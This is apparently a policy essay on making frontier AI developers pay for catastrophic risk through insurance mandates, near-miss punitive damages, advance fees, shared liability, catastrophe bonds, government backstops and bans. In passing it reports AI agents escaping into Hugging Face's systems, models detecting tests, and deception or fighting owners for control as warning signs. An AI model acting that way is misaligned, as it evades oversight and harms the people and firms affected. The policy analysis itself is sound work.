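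Requiring AI developers to buy more insurance than anyone will sell amounts to banning AI development until insurers agree to sell it. Trout calls stopping development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory" and proposes two ways to create an insurer that would provide the cover. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return its surpluses to them and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If they refused, the government could compel insurance companies to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks the ordinary market has rejected. Trout expects the association to cost developers more, so the threat of it should push them towards forming a mutual.

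He also wants the insurer to search systematically for new threats, perhaps in partnership with the government. Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not thought about, so this could be one of the more valuable parts of the proposal.

### How much difference $2 billion would make

Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, and it is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, the Los Angeles Times reports. A $2 billion insurance policy is 0.1 percent of the higher figure. A company's valuation is a poor guide to what it could pay after a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value. Cash is a better guide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash. The policy would add about 1.5 percent to that.

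The earlier example shows how little this changes. The developer there faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and could halve that chance for $40 million a year. If it had $131 billion to lose, the precaution would reduce its expected losses by $65.5 million a year, so it would take the precaution even without insurance. A $2 billion policy with a premium that accurately reflected the risk would add $1 million a year to that saving. The developer would still ignore almost 87 percent of the harm when deciding how much precaution to take.

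A $2 billion policy might even make the developer less careful about accidents it could pay for itself, if the insurer could not observe the developer's precautions. However, the policy would help victims by providing money they would not have to share with the developer's suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by the same commentary's estimate, so victims might have to compete with suppliers for its cash after a disaster.

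The case for a $2 billion limit therefore depends mainly on how the insurer would behave. Trout argues that an insurer with that much to lose could not just wait for claims and would have to study how accidents might happen. With annual premiums of 8 percent of the limit, five developers would pay the insurer a total of $800 million a year, enough to support a large team of engineers even after most of the money went to claims and capital.

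High premiums could also make discounts more effective. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected claims on a $2 billion policy would be $2 million a year, but a developer paying 8 percent would owe $160 million. A 25 percent discount would save it $40 million, enough to persuade even the developer with $10 billion of assets to take the precaution. But the insurer would offer that discount only if it believed the precaution removed a quarter of the risk, which it could not measure. As the insurer learned more and its premiums fell, the discount would shrink.

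The premium would do less to limit how much a developer does. A premium of $200 million, the top of Trout's range, would be just over 1 percent of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are more dangerous and charge them more. Trout agrees that this would be difficult, but replies that a government agency would have the same problem because nearly all the experts work for the developers. He adds that insurers can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover customers who do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

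He also points out that insurers could base premiums on things they can easily check, such as the size of the business and the industries that use its models. This would not reward a developer for safer training, but a developer that did more business would pay more. The reply is sound, but premiums this small compared with revenue would have only a slight effect on how much business a developer does.

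Weil argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to bear the risk of a catastrophe, even if it does not know the precise probability. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses. They could base AI premiums on the amount of computing used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer releases the model. If they charged more for whatever they could not assess, developers would have a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

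AI also changes quickly, so Weil proposes insuring the developer for a year at a time instead of insuring each model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a major training run or decided to release a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), or if a model turned out to be more capable than expected. These reassessments matter because Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, a rate that would produce eightfold growth during an annual policy.

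Both replies still have the weakness of relying on testing. An insurer can repeat its tests many times and still learn little if the model detects that it is being tested. The insurer may do better by inspecting the developer's security and containment, which do not depend on how the model behaves when observed.

### Small developers

A fixed requirement of $2 billion in cover could drive small developers out of business. At the rates Trout expects, a start-up with $500 million would spend between a quarter and two-fifths of that on the first year's premium. He responds that the requirement should apply only to frontier developers. If it did apply to smaller firms, the required cover could increase with the scale of their activity.

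He also argues that banning captives protects competition. If Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, they would not need an outside insurer, and smaller rivals might find nobody willing to cover them alone. Requiring every frontier developer to buy from the same insurer would make the large companies help create a market that smaller ones can use.

Reducing the insurance required of small developers to make it affordable would give the least cover to the firms with the least to lose, for which the judgment-proof problem is worst. A small developer may be less likely to cause a catastrophe because it does less, but the catastrophe could be just as large. Exempting small developers makes more sense if only expensive models are dangerous than if a small firm can get the same abilities cheaply by modifying a model that somebody else has released.

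Weil is less troubled by developers that cannot afford the premium. If a company has to slow down or change direction for that reason, he says, the system is working. This would be true if the premium reflected the harm the company was likely to cause. A premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit might instead reflect how few insurers were willing to sell, and a safe company could fail because insurers faced too little competition.

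### Insurers or auditors

Many proposals would use private auditors instead of insurers. A government would license independent verification organisations to check whether AI developers manage their risks properly, and the developers would usually choose and pay them. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies whose investments they rated. A developer could look for the most lenient auditor, and the government would need considerable expertise to notice.

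Supporters of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified products for more than a century and is now paid by the manufacturers of those products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they lost money when electrical faults burned down buildings. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because the people at risk are usually their own customers, whereas the victim of a rogue AI agent may never have dealt with the developer.

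An insurer has a stronger incentive than an auditor to assess risk accurately, since it pays if it is wrong. But this incentive weakens as losses become rarer. An insurer that underprices a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance may collect premiums for decades before anyone discovers the error. Weil recognises that even an insurer may be unable to pay for the most extreme losses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

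California chose an approach based on auditors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's Senate Bill 813 originally offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed a much weaker version in August and the governor signed it on 9 September.

The final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. An auditor may take a fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. If someone later sues the developer, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The governor also signed a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO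 Dive.

Removing the legal defence answers Weil's most serious objection, because a certified developer can still lose in court. The rule on fees removes only part of the conflict of interest. An auditor gains nothing directly from a favourable report, but it may hope that a satisfied customer will hire it again next year.

The law does not require insurance. Weil's survey of other measures covers a pilot scheme for auditors in Connecticut, a study in Virginia and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. None of these requires insurance either, and no jurisdiction appears to have passed a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. Weil thinks Congress could add such a requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act.

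Critics of private oversight worry that a government that leaves safety to insurers or auditors will never develop its own ability to regulate AI. Trout calls the concern well warranted but argues that private rules can lead to public ones, as when car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags. The threat of government action can also keep private regulators strict.

Weil's proposal shows why the worry is reasonable. He considers it an advantage that officials would need only to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, without judging which models are safe. But he also wants public oversight of the most extreme risks, which would require government staff who can make that judgment. The government would have to pay for this expertise separately, since running an insurance requirement would not provide it.

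### The liability rule behind the policy

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a state report about frontier AI, therefore objects to treating insurance as a substitute for liability. If the law excuses developers from paying for some harm, the insurer will not have to pay claims for it, and the premium will not reflect it. Even if a state required $2 billion of coverage, the policy could pay nothing because the victims could not prove negligence.

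The liability rule also affects what a single specialised insurer would do. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the usual practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering every frontier developer could then limit its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. It would have reason to bring the worst developer up to the usual level, but much less reason to pay for research that raised the level for everyone. Under strict liability it would pay for the harm even if the developer had followed usual practice, so better safety research would save it money.

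A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers. The liability would apply when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The model must be a general-purpose system trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and powerful enough to cause such harm. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model had acted on its own, and could not use a contract to make its customers pay.

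If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if someone else modified the model.

The institute's summary of the bill lists no insurance requirement. Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but they could still collect little from a judgment-proof developer unless a richer one had also contributed to the model.

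## Making developers pay for losses beyond any policy

Suppose an AI developer's technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. (COVID-19 caused larger direct health losses in the United States alone, according to Trout and colleagues.) No developer could pay $10 trillion and no insurer would cover it, so even with strict liability and a $2 billion policy, the developer could ignore nearly all of the danger. But the expected cost is only $100 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Several proposals try to make developers pay for such losses, either in advance or by spreading the cost among more people afterwards.

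### Punitive damages for near misses

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge AI developers for risk. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay victims for what they lost. They sometimes add punitive damages, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Under Weil's proposal, a developer whose system causes a small accident, with damages it can afford, would also pay for the much worse accident that might have happened.

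The extra damages have to add up, over time, to the expected cost of the disaster. If related small accidents have a 1 percent chance of happening each year, each one must carry

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

in extra damages. The developer then expects to pay $100 million a year on average. A precaution that halved the risk of both the small accidents and the disaster would save it $50 million a year, so it would be willing to spend up to that much.

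An award of $10 billion may bankrupt the firm. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion of assets, would lose everything. If the yearly chance of a small accident were only 0.1 percent, the award for each one would have to be $100 billion, and that developer could pay at most a tenth of it. Near-miss damages therefore work best when small accidents are much more common than the disaster, or when the developer is very rich.

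Weil would apply the extra damages only to harm too large to insure. He thinks policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, and he would start with a low threshold for these damages. A developer that showed it could buy $100 billion of cover would then owe extra damages only for risks above $100 billion. This gives developers a reason to find out how much insurance they can get.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a possible test case for Weil's rule. CSIS reports that the agents touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be modest, however alarming the escape was. Under Weil's rule, a court would also consider how much worse the escape could have been. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing to strengthen the community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

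Under Weil's proposal, a jury would hear rival experts and then estimate the risk that the people who trained and released the system should have seen at the time. He accepts that juries would be inaccurate, but thinks this matters little if they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. The argument is weaker for a developer that cannot pay the larger awards. If the correct award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, they are right on average. But a developer with only $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

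Trout expects the estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely from case to case. He also thinks developers might find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

American law would have to change too. Courts have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that did not happen, and the Constitution's due process clause limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensatory damages. If the small accident did $10 million of harm, the extra $10 billion would be a thousand times as much. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and a legislature could announce it before the first accident. A statute could remove the need to prove recklessness, but the due process limit would still apply.

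Many American states also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so that wrongdoers bear the punishment themselves. In those states, the required insurance would not cover the $10 billion, and the developer's premium would not reflect the risk of owing it. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would probably need to exempt near-miss damages from this rule.

Another objection is that developers might prevent only the small accidents. Suppose a developer adds a filter that halves the frequency of these accidents by stopping its model's clumsier misbehaviour, but leaves the disaster just as likely. The developer saves $50 million a year, and the public gets fewer warnings. To keep the charge at the right level, courts would have to notice the change and double the extra damages to $20 billion.

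Weil recognises this danger. He would base the extra damages partly on how far the measures that prevent the small accident would also prevent the disaster. A developer whose chatbot libels somebody would owe little extra, because better fact-checking does not stop a model from escaping its developer's control. The extra damages would be much larger if an agent broke out of a test. This correction is sensible, but it requires the jury to estimate a second quantity that nobody has measured.

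Some disasters may come without warning. Weil concedes that his scheme can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely accidents. For the others, he suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that they have to persuade a cautious insurer to cover a model before they train or release it.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related rule in 2023, which he called foom liability. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it.) His formula for the damages is

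D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are constants that lawmakers choose. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, out of a list of eight that includes self-improvement, deliberate deception and fighting the owner for control. If M and H together come to $10 million, three warning signs produce damages of $270 million when F is 3 and $10 billion when F is 10.

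A court can count warning signs more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. But lawmakers would have to choose F, with no better evidence than a jury has for Weil's probabilities.

### A government insurer that charges in advance

Trout would have the government collect the $100 million before anything goes wrong. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take on the cost of a disaster. He would measure size by effective compute, the number of FLOP adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee would be due whether or not a near miss occurs, and a developer that could never pay for the disaster may still be able to pay the fee.

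Trout acknowledges that this amounts to a tax on danger. Weil objected to such a tax, arguing that nobody can say how much danger one training run adds. Trout proposes estimating the danger with a yearly survey of experts, including those who work for the developers. A government department would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the experts would estimate how likely it is, for example the chance that a model trained with a given amount of compute causes it within a given period.

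Since nobody can check the answers, Trout would pay the experts using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a disaster exceeds 1 in 100,000. The experts predict on average that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. In a simplified version of the method, the score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high will tend to treat that opinion as evidence that others share it, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Telling the truth is the best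 strategy as long as most other experts do.

Developers have a reason to understate the danger of their own models. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that they affect only what its competitors pay. The developer might then exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models. Trout also suggests having independent experts greatly outnumber the developers, fining anyone who colludes, and rewarding whistleblowers.

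Even if this works, an honest answer can still be wrong. In a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts, cited in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents gave a chance of 25 percent or more. Paying these experts to be honest would not show which of them was right. The survey does at least produce an estimate before the disaster, and it draws on a wider group than one jury and the experts hired by each side.

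A fee based only on compute would also give developers little reason to be careful. Trout makes the same criticism of the indemnity fees that nuclear operators once paid to the government, which were proportional to a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. Similarly, a developer would have a reason to train smaller models, but a precaution that halved the danger would save it $50 million a year only if the experts knew about the precaution and the fee reflected it.

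Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose projects to support, and the government adds enough to bring each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the total is (5 × √1,000,000)², or $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. Most of the public money therefore goes to research that several developers want but that each would otherwise leave to the others.

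### Making rival developers share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as its compute and AI revenue. American states already run guaranty associations that work this way when an insurance company fails, and nuclear reactor operators share losses up to a fixed limit.

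In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion of assets had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and would not spend $40 million a year to halve that chance. Suppose it has four competitors, each able to pay $131 billion, and they would owe the other $990 billion. That is more than all four have, so each would lose everything it could pay, an expected loss of $131 million a year because of this one developer. The precaution would be worth $65.5 million a year to each competitor, so any one of them would gain by paying for it, though each would prefer that another did.

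The careless developer's incentive stays the same, since it can still lose no more than $10 billion. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its competitors. Friedman suggests they could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer as many large American law firms have done. They would also have more reason to share tools that detect and constrain dangerous behaviour in AI systems, because a competitor using such a tool would also reduce the inventor's expected losses.

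Such cooperation depends on developers' willingness to show competitors their training methods and security. An outside auditor or a mutual could keep the details confidential, but some company would first have to give it access.

Agreements between competitors may also break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need to be narrow, because companies could otherwise use it to agree to delay cheap models or to adopt standards that new competitors can't afford to meet.

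Shared liability could also encourage collusion in court. After an accident, every developer loses money if a judge holds one of them liable. Competitors' engineers may be best able to explain what went wrong, but their employers would have a strong reason to help the defence. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

He also considers whether competitors should pay before the responsible developer has run out of money. Making the developer exhaust its own money first keeps moral hazard low. But he worries that a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or that a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. He therefore considers having competitors start paying at a fixed threshold, or giving an official discretion to intervene, perhaps with the rescued developer repaying the money over time. Discretion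 seems a bad idea, because every frontier developer could claim that its research was too important to interrupt, and a developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

The industry as a whole can be judgment-proof too. In the example, the five developers together could pay $534 billion, a little over half of the harm. They could pay only about 5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. Weil similarly thinks that joint liability in general would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. These figures may be too high, because a disaster bad enough to ruin one AI company would probably wipe out much of the others' value before any court ordered them to pay.

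### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than AI developers or insurers. Catastrophe bonds pay investors a high rate of interest for taking on part of a risk, and insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds.

The developer sets up a separate company to sell the bonds. That company holds the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the collateral goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. The money is already set aside, so victims do not have to rely on the developer being solvent.

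The bond's coupon is the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss, which compensates investors for the risk. The multiple has usually been between two and five for existing bonds. For AI, the AI Frontiers article assumes an expected yearly loss of 2 percent of the collateral and a multiple of four to six, so the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support between $350 million and $500 million of collateral. According to the article, the collateral could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

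Even $5 billion is only half a percent of the $1,000 billion disaster. Bonds are an expensive way to get more cover, because they need a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated policies. Trout and colleagues report that bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

An expected loss of 2 percent also implies a fairly common disaster, one that would wipe out the bond about once in fifty years. The disaster with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance would add only 0.001 percent to the expected loss, so one could infer almost nothing about investors' view of it from a coupon of 10 percent or more.

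The bond must define its trigger, meaning exactly what counts as a disaster. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself, would release the money sooner but might do little harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set level. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless competitor could trigger a careful developer's bond. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, with a measurable event moving the money into escrow and a court deciding whether to release it.

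The likely buyers are hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this costs money, and they would presumably demand a higher coupon to pay for it.

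Each developer would pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, which would reward caution. AI Frontiers compares the index to a credit rating, but Weil's account of what rating agencies did before 2008 gives some reason to doubt that model, and much would depend on who paid for the index.

The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But a lack of buyers might only show that investors could not judge the danger. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, also in AI Frontiers, observes that bond markets, like insurance markets, will probably need data on past losses, and little such data exists for AI. Trout and colleagues also think that bonds cannot replace setting standards and auditing developers, since somebody has to assess the risk before selling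 it.

### Terrorism insurance and the case for a government backstop

Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism without properly pricing it. After losing $32.5 billion, they limited the cover or stopped selling it, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Banks often lend only to borrowers who have terrorism cover, so major construction projects and commercial flights came to a halt.

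Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the claims from a very large attack. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest. Neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion nationwide in a calendar year. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $4.8 billion, for a total of $1.16 billion. The government would pay the other $3.84 billion.

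Congress intended the programme to last three years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2027. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that a Senate committee had received a bill to extend it again.

Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the government can recover some of its costs through a surcharge on commercial policyholders generally, but the owner of a likely target pays nothing beforehand for the extra danger. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has caused moral hazard, though they give no figures. A free backstop would probably do more harm in AI because developers create the danger themselves, while the owner of an office tower can choose a safer site or hire more guards but has no control over whether terrorists exist.

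Britain set up a different system in 1993, after two IRA bombings in the City of London led reinsurers to withdraw. British insurers pay premiums into a mutual called Pool Re, which pays the government to guarantee its claims. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism, which shows that a backstop can expand to cover risks from new technology.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the one for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry-financed fund would pay the low tens of billions after that, and the government would pay the rest. Taxpayers would lose money only after developers and insurers had lost a good deal of their own.

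CSIS also points out where the nuclear comparison fails. Reactors stand in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single event, whereas a fault in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Congress would therefore have to define what kind of failure counts, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies them. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it.

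CSIS would first collect data on AI incidents, because Congress cannot set the size of the layers without that data. It presents the backstop as a precaution that will cost nothing if private insurers prove able to cover the losses. This is too optimistic, because a promise to pay for disasters can make developers less careful long before anyone claims on it. If private cover and the industry fund together paid $30 billion towards the $1,000 billion disaster, the government would pay the other 97 percent. If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a free promise to pay that share would be worth about $970 million a year.

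Refusing to set up a backstop would not entirely avoid the problem, because developers may expect a rescue anyway. Governments find it hard to abandon disaster victims or an important industry. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal promise at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or a premium. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. If the government charged each developer a premium for the top layer based on its risk, the backstop would become something close to Trout's government insurer and would need the same estimates.

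### When the loss is extinction

Shared liability, catastrophe bonds and backstops all depend on somebody paying after the disaster, so they cannot charge a developer for the risk of extinction. A bond's coupon, like an insurance premium, would not include that risk. Any of these schemes might still encourage precautions that also reduce it.

Near-miss damages and an advance fee could work, because the developer pays while everyone is still alive. Weil describes an accident that could have been worse, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the first risk adds $1 billion to the damages. The extinction risk adds $80 billion, almost 99 percent of the total, counting only the 8 billion people now living. If the developer's expert persuaded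 the jury that the chance of extinction was 1 in 100 million, the extra damages would fall from $81 billion to $1.8 billion.

The advance fee has the same weakness, but it can also cover an extinction that no small accident would foreshadow. No one would be left to compensate after an extinction, so the government could spend the money on safety research, as Trout suggests. A 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction would justify a fee of $800 million a year, which Anthropic could pay. A 1 in a million chance would justify $80 billion, nearly five times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counting future generations would raise both figures. At the higher risk estimate, the fee would probably put the developer out of business, much as a ban would.

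## How a prohibition changes incentives, and when it is preferable to insurance

A developer rich enough to pay an $80 billion fee could continue its work, but a ban leaves it no lawful way to do so. A ban reduces what the developer can earn from the technology and exposes it to punishment if it continues.

A ban probably stops most firms by cutting off their earnings. A developer that cannot lawfully sell its product loses its ordinary customers, and it cannot openly raise money or hire engineers. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans restrain research and commercial development more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work openly for organisations that try to obey the law, and they want funding and prestige. Businesses often avoid anything that might lead to a lawsuit. A government can also cut off the money without prosecuting the firm. A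 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some gamblers got round the law, but it kept a large American market from developing.

### When a firm will obey

Let G be what a firm would gain by breaking the ban, q the probability that the government catches it, and F the penalty. A firm that cares only about its average outcome obeys if

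G < qF

If the gain is $100 billion and the chance of detection is 0.5, the penalty must exceed $200 billion to deter the firm. A firm worth $50 billion cannot pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Even if a court took the $100 billion gain and everything the firm already owned, the firm would lose only $150 billion. Its expected loss would be $75 billion, so it would still gain $25 billion on average.

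A ban deters a developer more than liability does when the same assets are at stake. The developer in the earlier example had $10 billion and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Under strict liability it pays only if the catastrophe happens, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Under a ban with a 50 percent chance of detection, it can lose the $10 billion even if nothing goes wrong, so its expected loss is $5 billion, or 500 times as much.

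The penalty can also be smaller if the government catches the firm early. A firm that the government stops before it earns anything gains G only if it escapes detection, so it obeys if (1 − q)G < qF. With G at $100 billion, the penalty must exceed these amounts:

| Chance of detection | If the firm keeps its gain | If the government stops it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000bn | $900bn |
| 50% | $200bn | $100bn |
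| 90% | $111bn | $11bn |

If the chance of detection is 90 percent, the firm worth $50 billion could pay either penalty, though it could pay the $111 billion only because it would still have its gain. It could not pay any of the other penalties. Early detection matters even more for the public, because a fine collected after a pandemic has begun does nothing to stop the pandemic.

Governments enforce bans on dangerous technologies largely by trying to stop violations before they happen. They can require licences for related work, inspect sites and control scarce inputs. Sandberg notes that the general secrets of nuclear weapons got out, but that governments could still restrict access to the materials, processes and key components because the engineering is difficult. Governments have no similar way to restrict access to a virus that someone can make with common laboratory equipment.

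Criminal penalties for individuals also help. A prison sentence can deter a manager who has no money to lose, and the firm cannot serve it for him. An employee usually receives only a small part of the $100 billion. If each of 100 people working on a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. With five people the chance would be 5 percent, so small projects are much easier to hide. Prison is a weaker threat to someone whose government is protecting the project or who sincerely believes it will save lives.

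### Liability or direct control

A ban is the strictest form of safety regulation, in which the government controls an activity directly instead of charging for the harm it causes. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability.

Liability leaves decisions to firms, which is an advantage if they understand their risks better than the government does. This favours liability for AI, where most of the experts work for the developers, although it assumes that the developers judge their own risks soberly.

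Shavell also asks whether the firm could pay for all the harm, and whether it might escape a lawsuit. When the harm is catastrophic, the answers to both questions favour regulation. An insurance requirement helps with the firm's inability to pay, but only up to the policy limit. It does not help if nobody sues. Victims of a pandemic may never be able to prove which laboratory the virus came from, and an insurer that expects few successful claims will charge a low premium, however dangerous the laboratory is.

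Finally, regulation costs more to administer than liability, because a regulator has to monitor everyone all the time, while courts act only after an accident. That is a good reason not to require licenses for bicycles, but it matters little when a few developers could each cause $1 trillion of harm.

Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be "directly constrained in important ways". His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own. Regulators know too little, and firms discount harm that they could not pay for or might not be sued for. Using both is usually best, so a government might ban the most dangerous experiments and require insurance for the rest.

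This supports regulation in general, but a ban needs further justification. If the regulator knows of a precaution that would make the technology worth its remaining risk, it can order firms to take that precaution. A ban is better only if no known precaution is good enough, or if the regulator cannot tell whether firms are taking the required precautions.

### Prices, quantities and thresholds

An insurance premium puts a price on dangerous activity, while a ban limits its quantity to zero. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares these two kinds of control. A regulator that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result with either. When it is unsure what restraint will cost firms, setting a price leaves it unsure how much they will cut back, and setting a quantity leaves it unsure only of their costs.

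Suppose an activity is harmless up to 100 units and causes a catastrophe beyond that. Each unit is worth $1 less to firms than the one before, but the regulator does not know whether the first is worth about $190 or $210. With a tax of $100 a unit, firms continue until the next unit is worth only $100, so they stop at either 90 units or 110, and 110 causes a catastrophe. A tax of $110 is safe, but firms then stop at either 80 units or 100. If they stop at 80, society loses 20 harmless units worth about $100 each. A limit of 100 units prevents the catastrophe and still allows every harmless unit.

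Weitzman's general result, for costs and benefits that curve smoothly, is that the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ² × (C″ − |B″|) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the marginal cost of safety, C″ is how steeply that cost rises as firms provide more safety, and |B″| is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. The quantity limit is better when the marginal benefit changes more steeply than the marginal cost, as it does near a threshold. Uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula, so not knowing how bad a disaster would be is no reason by itself to prefer either instrument. Weitzman adds that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. In his example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring in too few aircraft, so it is better to order the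 flights, even if that costs more than necessary.

Prices do better when there are many independent firms, because those that can cut back cheaply will do most of the cutting. This advantage is small for frontier AI, which has only a few developers using similar methods.

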